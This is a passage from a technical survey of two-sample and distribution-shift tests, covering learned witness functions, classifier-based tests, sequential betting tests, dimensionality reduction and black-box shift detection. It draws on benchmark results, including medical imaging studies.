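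Both methods test on all the data, but they need more computation. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how the computation grows. With 2,000 items in each sample, 10 kernels and 200 reshuffles, its formula for MMD-FUSE gives about 8 billion basic steps. A learned kernel tested on half of the same data takes about 200 million, not counting training. Neither method can detect much if all its kernels suit the data badly, as Gaussian kernels may when applied to the pixels of photographs.

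### Learned witness functions and flow-based tests

A tester can also skip the kernel and learn the witness function directly. A model trained on half of the data learns to give high scores to reference items and low scores to comparison items. The test then compares the two samples' average scores on the other half. It computes each score once, and a reshuffle only moves scores between the samples, so 200 reshuffles of 1,000 held-out items per sample take a few hundred thousand steps. AutoTST does this with automated machine-learning software that chooses and trains the model. Again, the data used for training can't be used for the test.

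Two tests from 2026 learn their witness with techniques from flow-based generative models, networks that produce images by gradually moving random points until they resemble real data. Wang and colleagues randomly pair reference items x with comparison items y and pick a point on the straight line between them. A network learns to predict the displacement y − x from that point alone. If p = q, x and y are interchangeable, so at the midpoint the displacement is equally likely to point either way and the best prediction is zero. If the reference items are {0, 1} and the comparison items are {2, 3}, the possible displacements are 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the best prediction is positive.

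The test multiplies the predicted displacement by the actual one for each held-out pair and averages the products. Swapping the two items in a pair reverses the sign of its product, so random sign flips provide the baseline for a p-value. For points away from the middle, the method mirrors the point at random to keep this symmetry. The network can learn by ordinary regression or, much like a learned kernel, by maximising a signal-to-noise ratio.

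Wang and colleagues compared 1,000 real photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection with 1,000 images from each of four generators. The version that maximised the ratio detected the difference in 32% to 60% of trials, depending on the generator, and had the most power on three of the four. On the fourth, MMD-FUSE detected the difference in 79% of trials, compared with 60% for the ratio-maximising version. The ratio-maximising version also did better than the MMD tests at separating CIFAR-10 from its near-copy CIFAR-10.1. Wang and colleagues say a main limitation is that splitting the data leaves only half of it for the test.

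In *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference*, English, Lai and colleagues (2026) instead add random noise to the items and train two networks, one on each dataset, to remove it. A held-out item's score is the difference between the two networks' errors on it. Each network should make smaller errors on items from the distribution it was trained on. They proved that ideal noise-removing networks for the two distributions are identical at a given noise level only if p = q. The test averages the scores over many noise levels and reshuffles them to get a p-value. The scores also show which items contributed most to a rejection.

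They compared their test with earlier ones, using the same total amount of data for each. One of the four benchmarks was a simulated mixture with 10 features, in which only the correlation between two features changed. In the other three, a tenth of the comparison images came from a different class: 8s among 3s in MNIST, right lungs among left lungs in CT scans, and ankle boots among sneakers in Fashion-MNIST. The table gives the power in 250 tests at the 5% level.

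| Benchmark | Items per dataset, including training | Best of four noise-removal variants | AutoTST | MMDAgg | Gaussian kernel with learned bandwidth | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mixture | 4,000 | 96% | 83% | 70% | 49% | 31% |
| MNIST | 400 | 67% | 42% | 31% | 26% | 15% |
| Lung scans | 400 | 97% | 64% | 44% | 26% | 18% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 400 | 98% | 62% | 96% | 51% | 17% |

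The deep kernel had less power than MMDAgg on every benchmark, and less than a Gaussian kernel with only its bandwidth learned. Two hundred training images per dataset are probably too few to train a whole network for this purpose, so methods that learn little or nothing work better with small samples. A fixed set of kernels can be nearly as good as the newest method when the kernels suit the data, as on Fashion-MNIST.

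The column for the noise-removal test somewhat overstates the test's power, because it shows the best of four variants for each benchmark. The variants differ in what the networks predict and in how the test weights the noise levels, and none was best on all four benchmarks. On Fashion-MNIST, two of the four variants had less power than MMDAgg at every sample size. A tester with new data has to choose a variant before seeing the results, or correct for having tried several.

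## Training a classifier to tell the two samples apart

Learned kernels and witness functions often need a specially designed training target. A classifier two-sample test uses an ordinary classifier instead: if a model can tell reference items from comparison items more often than chance allows, the two distributions differ. The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed testing with classifiers in the early 2000s. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the now-standard procedure in five steps:

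1. Label every reference item 0 and every comparison item 1.
2. Shuffle the pooled items and split them into a training part and a held-out part, usually of equal size.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Predict the labels of the held-out items and count the correct answers.
5. Work out how likely it is that guessing would get at least as many right, and report a shift if that probability is below the significance level.

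The labels record only which sample each item came from, so nobody has to mark images as tumour or healthy tissue. However, training uses up items from both samples. Koch and colleagues, whose classifier test did well on medical images, note that KS tests on an existing model's outputs, by contrast, need no comparison items for training.

### Accuracy against chance

If the samples are the same size and p = q, an item's content carries no information about its label, so the classifier is right on each held-out item with probability 1/2, whatever it has learned. The number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses.

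A classifier that guesses at random on 1,000 held-out items gets 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8. If a trained classifier gets 530 right, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is about 0.03, and the probability of a result at least that far from 500 in either direction is about 0.06. The tester therefore has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before seeing the result. The one-sided test is the natural choice because training is meant to raise accuracy. Wang and colleagues use a one-sided test for their flow-based witness for the same reason.

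Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for power. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and there are n held-out items, then at the one-sided 5% level

power ≈ Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. The smallest detectable ε shrinks with the square root of n.

| Held-out items | Correct answers needed to reject | True accuracy needed for 80% power |
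|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 51.2% |

A classifier with 54% accuracy is good enough to detect a shift with 1,000 items, even though it would be useless for sorting them individually.

### Why the items must be held out

Testing on the training items would produce false alarms, as it would with a learned kernel. For example, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training item scores 100% on the training part even when p = q, because each item is its own nearest neighbour. On held-out items, the copied label is uninformative when p = q, so accuracy is about 50%. The false alarm rate is correct only because the classifier is fixed before the held-out labels are used. Choosing between several models by their held-out accuracy would break this condition, but choosing by cross-validation within the training part would not.

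*Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning* (2019) explains that a small training set may leave the classifier unable to find the difference, and a small held-out set leaves the test with little power. Most testers split the data in half. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is the best split for one simple linear classifier, but no such result exists for classifiers in general. For learned kernels, Liu and colleagues derived a bound on power that favours training on a smaller and smaller share of the data as the samples grow.

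A permutation test can replace the binomial calculation, and Kim and colleagues describe two forms. The faster one reshuffles only the held-out labels and keeps the trained classifier. The slower one reshuffles all the labels and trains a new classifier each time, so 200 reshuffles require 200 more training runs. Both keep the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level. The slower one may have more power, because accuracy on a fixed held-out set can take only a limited number of values, which can make the faster one's threshold stricter than necessary.

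### Samples of different sizes

With 900 reference items and 100 comparison items held out, a classifier that labels every item "reference" is right 90% of the time, even though it can't tell the samples apart. Kim and colleagues therefore compute the accuracy on each sample and average the two. This classifier then scores 100% on the reference items and 0% on the comparison items, which averages to 50%. Chance accuracy is 50% whatever the sample sizes.

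The smaller sample still limits the test. If a classifier is right on 55% of each sample, the normal approximation that Kim and colleagues use gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0007 with 500 items on each side, but 0.028 with 900 on one side and 100 on the other.

Training also needs an adjustment when the samples differ in size. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, weight the average error on each sample by the other sample's share of the data. With 900 reference items and 100 comparison items, the average error on the comparison items gets a weight of 0.9 and the average error on the reference items gets 0.1. An average over 100 items is noisier than one over 900, so low variation in the scores matters more within the smaller sample.

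### Scores instead of right and wrong answers

Most classifiers give each item a probability of belonging to the comparison sample. Accuracy ignores how confident each prediction is, so a guess made at 51% counts the same as one made at 99%. A score-based test uses this confidence by comparing the average scores of the held-out samples, as the tests with learned witness functions do.

Suppose each held-out sample has 500 photographs, of which 490 are ordinary. The other ten are black-and-white in the reference sample and sepia in the comparison sample. An ideal classifier scores the ordinary photographs 0.5, the black-and-white ones 0 and the sepia ones 1. If it has to choose a sample for each photograph, it gets the 20 unusual ones right and guesses on the other 980, so it gets about 510 out of 1,000 right, which gives a p-value of 0.27. In the score-based test, the ordinary photographs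 cancel out, and the chance that reshuffling would put all ten sepia photographs in the comparison sample and all ten black-and-white ones in the reference sample is about one in a million.

Kübler and colleagues show that accuracy is a difference in average scores, with every score rounded to 0 or 1. They measured the effect of rounding on the simulated image shifts from *Failing Loudly*, using the same trained classifiers with and without rounding. With 1,000 items per sample, rounding reduced the average power from 67% to 59%. With 10,000, it made almost no difference (87% against 86%).

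Many testers average the logit, or log-odds, which is log(s/(1 − s)) for a score s. Cheng and Cloninger (2019) introduced this version in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*. One theoretical reason to prefer it is that, if a tester knew both distributions exactly, the most powerful test would use the ratio of their densities, and the classifier estimates that ratio. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out that the odds s/(1 − s) equal the ratio at each item, up to a known constant.

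In practice, the mean logit usually has more power than accuracy, but not always. Across four benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found an average power of 66% for the mean logit and 55% for accuracy. On particle-physics data, the mean logit's power was higher than accuracy's with 3,000 items (40% against 26%) but lower with 5,000 (45% against 59%). One possible reason is that log-odds have no upper limit, so a few overconfident scores can dominate an average.

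### The classifier as a learned witness function

A classifier's score is a learned witness function, and Liu and colleagues show exactly how it relates to MMD. If f(x) is the score, the score-based test is an MMD test with the kernel f(x) × f(y), so it compares only the two samples' average scores. Unlike a test with a Gaussian kernel, it therefore cannot detect a difference that the classifier did not learn.

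Cheng and Cloninger compared witness functions on a simple problem where the reference distribution is a standard normal and the comparison distribution has a small extra bump three standard deviations out. To gauge power, they divided the average difference in witness values by its standard deviation, and got 0.27 for the logit, 0.26 for accuracy and 0.21 for a Gaussian kernel. The number of items needed varies with the inverse square of this ratio, so accuracy needs about 9% more items than the logit here, and the Gaussian witness about 70% more.

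Kim and colleagues proved that if a classifier's true accuracy stays above one half by some fixed amount as the samples grow, the power of the accuracy test approaches 100%, for any classifier and any number of features. They also studied a harder case, in which two normal distributions differ only in their means and the difference shrinks until even the best classifier is barely above chance. The accuracy test can still detect that shift, but it needs at least 1.77 times as much data as Hotelling's test, the classical test for a difference between several means.

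That factor applies to a problem Hotelling's test was designed for. But with images of two species of beetle, an example from Kim and colleagues, nobody could say in advance which averages should differ. They recommend a tailored test when data are scarce and the tester can specify the difference that matters, and a classifier when data are plentiful and structured and the difference is hard to specify. This seems right, and it also explains why the same tests can rank differently in studies that use different kinds of shift.

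### Automated model selection

The tester still has to choose a classifier. Kübler and colleagues' AutoTST automates this choice with AutoGluon, a program that trains many kinds of model within a time limit (five minutes by default in their experiments), tunes them and combines the best. AutoGluon uses only the training part of the data.

This works because standard training turns out to have the right target. Let r be the expected difference in average scores, in standard errors, divided by the square root of the number of held-out items. Power rises with r. Kübler and colleagues proved that, for equal samples and a score on its best scale,

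expected squared error = 0.25 / (1 + r²)

so the model with the lowest squared error also has the highest power. A model that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. Lowering that to 0.248 gives an r of 0.09, which is enough for about 88% power with 1,000 held-out items. A tester can thus use off-the-shelf software, with no need for the custom objectives that deep kernels require.

The choice of classifier greatly affects the test's power. In *Failing Loudly*, a classifier with one fixed architecture did poorly on small samples. On the same shifts, automated model selection raised the power with 100 items per sample from 21% to 43%, even with scores rounded to 0 or 1. Kübler and colleagues still advise testers to use what they know about the data. For example, a t-test is better if each item is a single normally distributed measurement and the samples can differ only in their means.

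### Looking at the items the classifier separates best

After a rejection, the tester can sort the held-out items by classifier score and look at both ends of the list. This is a particular strength of classifier tests. A KS test can identify a feature that differs, but a single pixel rarely means much to a person, and a Gaussian kernel's witness function is often too coarse for images.

Cheng and Cloninger compared a classifier with a Gaussian kernel on MNIST digits. Their comparison sample had 250 held-out images, of which 100 came from a generative model. They used each method to pick the 100 images most likely to be fake. About 90 of the classifier's picks were fake, against about 60 of the kernel's, even though they had tuned the kernel's bandwidth. Picking at random would have found 40.

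The tester should inspect only held-out items, since a high score on a training item may reflect memorization. Looking at several dozen of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring items also helps, because some item always has the highest score, even when nothing has shifted. For tabular data, the classifier's feature importances can show which columns separate the samples.

The classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the size of the shift. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, use the fact that the total variation distance between p and q is at least twice the amount by which the true accuracy exceeds one half. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of items, so a true accuracy of 54% means that they differ by at least 8 percentage points on some set. The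 bound is weaker when the accuracy is only an estimate. If the classifier labels 530 of 1,000 items correctly, the estimated bound is 6 points, but its 95% lower limit is only about 0.8.

A classifier's overall accuracy can be low even when the two samples differ strongly in one region of the data. Lu and colleagues compare road tests of self-driving cars, where two test periods may differ mainly in how often other drivers cut in. They average the classifier's scores over each item's nearest neighbours and look for neighbourhoods where the average is far from one half. In a simulated example where the samples differed in only one region, overall accuracy was 53.1%.

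### When the classifier learns the wrong difference

A classifier can learn any cue that separates the samples, including cues irrelevant to the question. If all the reference images are PNG files and all the comparison images are JPEGs, a network may reach 99% accuracy from compression marks too faint for a person to see. The test would then be correct to reject the hypothesis that the samples come from the same distribution, but this would not show that the images differ in content.

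| Artefact | How it separates the samples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| File format | JPEG compression leaves a faint grid of 8-by-8 blocks | Compress both samples again with the same settings and retest |
| Resolution | Resizing changes sharpness, even if all images end up the same size | Shrink both samples to a much smaller common size and retest |
| Ordering | The first 1,000 rows of a sorted file contain only some classes or dates | Draw both samples at random, and remove row numbers, file names and timestamps |
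| Duplicates | The classifier recognises copies of its training items | Find copies and keep each group on one side of the split |

Saving a JPEG as a PNG does not remove the block pattern, so converting the files to one format is not enough to remove the differences between formats. To check the effect of format more directly, the tester converts a random half of the reference sample to the comparison sample's format and trains a classifier to tell the halves apart. Any accuracy clearly above 50% must come from the format. A classifier trained only on file size, width and height is a quick first check.

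Duplicates are worse than the other artefacts because they cause false alarms. Suppose each sample has 1,000 files, consisting of 500 photographs saved twice each, and all the photographs come from one source. After a random split in half, about half of the held-out files have a copy in the training part. A classifier that memorises the training files labels all of those correctly and about half of the rest by chance, so it reaches about 75% accuracy even though there is no shift.

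Items that appear in both samples lower the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the two samples are the same 1,000 files. When a held-out file's copy is in the training part, the copy has the opposite label, so a classifier that memorises its training data gets the held-out file wrong. Accuracy falls to about 25%, and a two-sided test would report a shift between two identical datasets, which is another reason to use a one-sided test. Accuracy far below 50% is a strong sign of shared items, and the tester should look for them directly.

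### Testing as the data arrive

The tests so far need a sample size fixed in advance. A tester who checks the p-value after each new batch and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 gets too many false alarms. With five equally spaced checks of an ordinary two-sided test, the false alarm rate is about 14%.

Sequential tests based on betting don't need a fixed split between training and test data, because they test the classifier on each item before adding that item to the training data. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1. For each new item, the current classifier assigns a probability to each label before the true one is revealed, and the tester multiplies the stake by twice the probability assigned to the true label. A probability of 54% multiplies the stake by 1.08, while 46% multiplies it by 0.92.

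If p = q, each label is a fair coin toss, and the expected factor is 1 whatever the classifier predicts. The stake is then an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the stake after every item and stop as soon as it reaches 20, while keeping the false alarm rate at or below 5%. If a shift exists and the classifier's predictions are reliably better than a coin toss, the stake eventually passes any threshold.

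If a classifier is right 54% of the time and always gives its guess a probability of 54%, the stake takes about 940 items on average to reach 20. That is close to the 1,000 that a fixed test needs for 80% power, and the tester doesn't have to guess the size of the shift beforehand. But because the tester is free to stop early, the betting test can fail to reject when the fixed test would. For example, after 530 correct answers out of 1,000, the stake would be about 5, far short of 20, while the fixed one-sided test would reject.

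The guarantee holds only if the next label is unpredictable when p = q. The tester can arrange this by tossing a coin to decide which sample to draw from next. If all the reference items come first, a model can learn to predict the labels from their order, and the stake will grow even though nothing has shifted.

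## Reducing the data before testing

A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers. As the number of features grows, the Bonferroni correction requires a larger gap in each KS test, the true MMD can shrink faster than the chance variation in its estimate, and a classifier needs more items to learn what separates the samples. Most testers therefore compress each item before testing, often to a few dozen numbers.

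*A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) explains the gain for kernel tests with a theorem by Yan and Zhang, which relates the differences a test can detect to the number of items and the number of features, d. If the number of items grows more slowly than √d, the test detects mainly differences in the means and the total variance. With more items, up to the order of d^1.5, it also detects differences in the covariances, and up to d^2.5 it detects differences in third moments, such as skewness. The theorem concerns limits, so it is only a rough guide for real samples. By that guide, 1,000 images of 784 pixels fall in the second range, since 784^1.5 is about 22,000. The same images compressed to 32 features fall in the third, since 32^1.5 is about 180 and 32^2.5 is about 5,800.

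### Differences that compression hides

Let f be the rule that compresses an item x. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) points out that if p = q, then f(x) has the same distribution in both samples. A shift in the compressed data therefore means a shift in the original data, and a rule fixed beforehand adds no false alarms. However, a test on the compressed data can miss a shift, because two different distributions can become identical after compression.

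Suppose a digit classifier first divides each image by its brightest pixel value. If every comparison image is 50% brighter than it would have been in the reference sample, the division cancels the change and the outputs stay the same. A test on the raw pixels could detect the extra brightness, but a test on the outputs would reject only at its false alarm rate, however many images the tester collected.

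Few classifiers ignore a change so completely, but Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) measured a case that comes close in *MAGDiff*. They blurred half of the comparison images of MNIST digits and ran KS tests with 100 images per sample. At the strongest of six levels of blur, tests on the classifier's outputs detected the shift in 5% of trials, while tests on features from inside the same network detected it in 92%. Almost none of the information about the blur in those features reached the outputs.

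Whether this is a fault depends on what the tester wants to know. For an engineer who only wants to know whether the classifier still works, it may be useful that harmless changes don't affect the outputs. The same insensitivity would mislead someone who wants to know whether two sets of images came from the same source.

Summaries of a whole sample can hide differences in the same way. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, compares a hollow shell of points with a filled ball. In two dimensions, points on a ring of radius 0.71 have the same mean and covariance as points spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, so a test that compares only means and covariances can't distinguish them.

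### What each reduction keeps

| Reduction | What the tester computes for each item | What tends to survive | What tends to disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Weighted sums of the features, along the directions in which items vary most | Broad differences, such as overall brightness | Changes in directions in which items vary little |
| Sparse random projection | Weighted sums with random weights, most of them zero | Approximate distances between items | Small changes in a few features |
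| Trained autoencoder | The narrow middle layer of a network that learned to rebuild its input | Whatever helps to rebuild the item | Fine detail that adds little to the error |
| Untrained autoencoder | The same layer, with random weights | A random mixture of local patterns | Hard to predict |
| Task-classifier outputs | The probability of each class, or the predicted class | Changes in the class mix, and changes that confuse the classifier | Anything irrelevant to the task |
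| Hidden-layer features | Numbers from a layer before the output | More of the item's appearance | Detail that earlier layers have already discarded |
| Self-supervised encoder | Features from a network that learned without labels | General appearance and content | Variation that the training taught it to ignore |
| Text embedding | A list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together | Topic and meaning | Often formatting, spelling and exact figures |

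Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most common of these. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, 32 components kept about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10. *CHASM* (2026), which presents a method for detecting changes in data streams, prefers PCA to random projection and to a trained projection because it takes little compute, needs no separate training and works on many kinds of data.

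But the components with the most variance are not always the ones that reveal a shift. In the height and weight example, if each variable is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the first component is in effect their sum, with a variance of 1.9, and the second is their difference, with a variance of 0.1. If everyone in the comparison sample is heavier by half a standard deviation but no taller, the mean of the first component moves by only 0.26 of that component's standard deviation, and the mean of the second moves by 1.12. A tester who kept only the first would discard most of the evidence. If people are both taller and heavier by half a standard deviation, the first mean moves by 0.51 and the second doesn't move at all.

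Researchers disagree about which principal components to keep. *Linear-time Detection of Non-linear Changes in Massively High Dimensional Time Series* (2015) cites one pair of researchers who keep those with the least variance and another group who argue for those with the most. *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (2019) finds that the low-variance components are usually the most sensitive, especially when only a few features change, based on theory for two features and simulations with more. In the simulations, however, which components are most sensitive depends strongly on the correlations between features and the type of change, so no fixed rule is reliable for an unknown shift.

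A sparse random projection avoids the question because its weights are drawn at random, without using the data. For inputs with d dimensions, each weight is nonzero with probability 1/√d, so a feature computed from a 784-pixel image uses about 28 pixels. The squared distance between two typical images, estimated from 32 such features, is off by roughly a quarter.

An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses the item and a decoder that rebuilds it. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. An untrained autoencoder keeps its random starting weights, so it works like a random projection, except that it is nonlinear and mixes neighbouring pixels. In the 2019 comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, the untrained version combined with MMD did slightly better than the trained version combined with MMD.

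#### Features from inside a classifier

A task classifier's outputs are convenient because the model usually exists already. Its hidden layers contain more information, but each often has thousands of values. Arnal and colleagues compress a layer by recording the signal on each of its connections, averaging these signals over the training images of each class, and describing a new image by its distance from each class average. With ten classes, this gives ten numbers, as many as the classifier outputs, so the Bonferroni correction is equally strict for both.

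Across all the datasets, types of shift and strengths tested, these distances gave an average power of 41% with 100 images, against 25% for the outputs. With 1,000 images, the averages were 80% and 59%. Power also depended on the layer. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the last layer before the output did slightly worse than the outputs (45% against 46%), while the third from last reached 54%. The hidden layers did no better than the outputs at detecting label shift, which makes sense because the outputs are the network's best summary of the label.

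Outputs did better in a study on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) tested one network's outputs and last hidden layer, each with KS tests and with MMD. It scored each combination by the chance that it ranks a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, so guessing scores 50%.

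| Images in the batch | Outputs, KS | Hidden layer, KS | Outputs, MMD | Hidden layer, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 72% | 54% | 75% |
| 50 | 87% | 81% | 73% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 86% | 85% | 83% |

Using the hidden layer worked better for the smallest batches, and KS tests on the outputs worked better for the largest. The experiment's design favoured KS tests on the outputs in two ways. Several of the shifts used images made or selected to fool classifiers, which naturally disturb the outputs. The KS tests also used all 49,000 reference images, while the MMD tests used at most 1,000 to save computation.

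#### Encoders trained without labels

A self-supervised encoder learns from unlabelled data. SimCLR, a widely used method, makes two altered copies of each image and trains the encoder to give the copies similar features and different images different features. The alterations usually include changes in colour and brightness, so the encoder may also partly learn to ignore differences in brightness.

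Text needs an encoder because words have no natural numerical values. Kaleche found that, for sentence embeddings, a Gaussian kernel separated the samples best when its bandwidth was close to the size of the structure that had changed (the median ratio was 1.12 over 26 measurements). In another experiment by Kaleche, a simulated attacker altered the embeddings while keeping four simpler statistics, including the mean and the covariance, almost unchanged. The change could not be detected with any of those four statistics, only with a kernel test that used a suitable bandwidth.

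### Black-box shift detection

Black-box shift detection means testing an existing classifier's outputs for a shift. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for label shift, this compression loses nothing that matters, provided three conditions hold:

1. The shift is a pure label shift, so the items within each class have the same distribution in both samples: p(x|y) = q(x|y).
2. Every class in the comparison distribution also occurs in the reference distribution.
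3. The classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class for items of each true class, is invertible.

The proof is short. Write ŷ for the predicted class. The prediction depends only on the item x, so if the items within each class have not changed, neither have the predictions within each class: q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). The overall share of each prediction is then a weighted sum over the true classes:

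q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) × q(y)

The same equation holds for the reference sample with p(y) in place of q(y). If both samples have the same label mix, the two sums are equal, so the mix of predicted classes is also the same. Conversely, if the mix of predicted classes is the same and the matrix is invertible, the label mix must be the same, because only one label mix can produce those predictions. With an invertible matrix, the mix of predicted classes therefore shifts exactly when the mix of true classes does, and the tester needs no labels for the comparison sample.

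Suppose a classifier flags 90% of tumour patches and 20% of healthy ones. If a share t of the patches contain tumour, it flags

0.9t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.7t

of them. With tumour in half of the patches it flags 55%, and with tumour in a tenth it flags 27%. The tester can also run the calculation backwards and recover t from the share flagged. The classifier need not be accurate, but a better one helps, because the 0.7 shrinks a change of 40 points in the labels to 28 points in the predictions. A classifier that flagged 60% of both classes would always flag 60%, and the test would have no power.

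Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier whose confusion matrix has the highest minimum singular value, which is zero when the matrix is not invertible. They tested the method on MNIST by removing some of the 5s from one sample. When half of the 5s were removed, KS tests on the outputs of a small network had more power than a kernel test on the pixels, and nearly as much as a test on the true labels. Training the network for longer increased the power further.

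#### When the conditions fail

The first condition is the most likely to fail, and when it does, the predictions no longer track the label mix. Suppose the share of tumour patches falls from a half to a tenth while a new stain makes the classifier flag 51% of healthy patches instead of 20%. The classifier still flags 55% of all patches because the two changes cancel, so a test on the predicted classes detects no shift. A new stain can also change the predictions when the label mix stays the same, and the tester may then wrongly conclude that tumours have become rarer or more common.

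Lipton and colleagues describe a way to check whether only the label proportions have changed. The tester estimates the new proportions from the model's predictions, reweights the reference sample to match them, and uses a kernel test to compare its inputs with those in the new sample. If only the proportions changed, any remaining difference should be no larger than chance and estimation error would produce.

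The second condition fails when the comparison sample contains a class that the reference sample lacks. The classifier has to give those items one of the old labels. If it happened to flag 55% of the patches from some new type of tissue, adding any number of them to the sample would leave the share flagged unchanged.

The third condition fails when the classifier can't separate some of the classes. For example, if it gives cats and dogs the same pattern of predictions, replacing every cat with a dog doesn't change the overall pattern. The condition also fails when a disease is so rare that the classifier never predicts it. Predicted probabilities may still work in that case, because the average probability of the disease can rise even if it is never the most likely class. The tester can also merge the classes that the classifier confuses, but then can't detect changes within the merged group.

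### Outputs and encoder features on medical images

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared outputs with encoder features on shifts that hospitals face. They used two collections of chest X-rays (RSNA Pneumonia and PadChest), one of mammograms (EMBED), and one of retinal photographs assembled from three public sources. In each collection they varied the share of patients with each diagnosis or, for the mammograms, each level of breast density (prevalence shift, another name for label shift). They also varied the share of women in the chest X-ray collections, the mix of scanners in PadChest and EMBED, and the mix of sources in the retinal photographs.

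The output test was a KS test on each class probability, with a Bonferroni correction. The feature test reduced the last-layer features of an encoder to 32 principal components and applied MMD with a Gaussian kernel. The reference samples had 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 retinal photographs or 1,000 mammography exams of four images each. The comparison samples had 100 to 1,000 images, or 50 to 250 exams for mammography. Roschewitz and colleagues drew new samples 200 times for each setting and counted how often each test detected the shift.

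| Shift | Comparison sample | Outputs with KS | Encoder features with MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, average over datasets | 1,000 images | Significantly better than features | Under 50% |
| Share of women, chest X-rays | 250 images | Under 5% | 85% on average (self-supervised encoders) |
| Share of women, chest X-rays | 1,000 images | Under 5% | 100% (self-supervised encoders) |
| Scanner, mammograms | 250 exams | 25% | At least 80% (all but the random encoder) |

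The output test detected gender shifts no more often than its false alarm rate. As with the brighter digits, the shift probably has little effect on the classifier's outputs, since a patient's sex is of little use in predicting pneumonia. The output test is better suited to shifts in prevalence, because the outputs measure prevalence almost directly, whereas in general features it is a small change among many sources of variation.

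The two columns differ in both the representation and the test, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Comparing the encoders avoids this problem, since all of them used MMD. Self-supervised encoders did best. One had learned from ordinary photographs in ImageNet and another from medical images of the same type as the test data. The ImageNet version sometimes did better than the medical one on PadChest and EMBED, especially for subtle shifts and small samples. On the retinal photographs, the self-supervised encoders did equally well, including RetFound, a large public model trained on retinal images. Encoders trained with labels did worse, whether the labels were ImageNet classes or the medical diagnosis. Neither kind detected a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% in the RSNA X-rays, even with large samples.

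Tian and colleagues advise against SimCLR for two-sample tests because, they argue, it learns to separate individual images and so describes the whole sample poorly. But the encoders that did best for Roschewitz and colleagues used SimCLR. Tian and colleagues' advice concerns encoders trained on the samples being tested, which are usually small, so it may not apply to an encoder already trained on a large collection of images.

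#### Combining the two tests

Since the two tests miss different shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues also ran both and applied one Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. With two classes there are three p-values, and the combined detector detects a shift if any of them falls below 0.017. It did best overall and, with 1,000 images, detected nearly every shift in more than 80% of draws. Arnal and colleagues, however, found little benefit from adding their ten hidden-layer distances to the ten outputs, which they attribute to the stricter correction. Adding one multivariate test to a few KS tests requires a much milder correction.

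False alarm rates stayed near 5%, except on the mammograms, where the output test and the combined detector had somewhat higher rates. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to small samples and very unequal classes. Another likely cause is that the KS test treats the four images of an exam as independent, although they show the same patient. The MMD test reshuffled whole exams, and it did not have a higher false alarm rate.

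After detecting a shift, they try to identify its type, using much the same reasoning as Lipton and colleagues' check. They estimate the comparison sample's prevalence, resample the reference images to match it and test the features again. If the difference is no longer significant, they call it a prevalence shift. If it persists, they conclude that the images themselves have changed, and run a further test on the outputs to see whether prevalence has changed as well. With 1,000 images, they correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. The method treats a non-significant result as "no difference", so when the sample is too small it can mistake a subtle change in the images for a pure prevalence shift.

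### Fitting the reduction without causing false alarms

A reduction adds no false alarms if the tester fixes it before seeing the data. Many reductions must be learned from data, however, and learning them from the tested samples can invalidate the test. For example, choosing the representation that best separates the two samples and then testing on the same items causes too many false alarms, as *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns for learned kernels.

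A less obvious mistake is to fit PCA to the reference sample alone and then compare that same sample with the new one. Suppose each sample has 100 items with 1,000 independent standard normal features, so nothing has shifted. PCA finds the direction in which the reference items are most spread out, and their standard deviation along it is about 4.2. PCA did not use the comparison items to choose that direction, so their standard deviation along it is about 1. The largest gap between the two cumulative curves is about 0.30, well above the 0.19 threshold for a single KS test, so the test will nearly always report a shift. Networks trained on the reference sample cause the same problem. An autoencoder usually reconstructs its training items better than new ones, and a classifier is usually more confident about items it was trained on.

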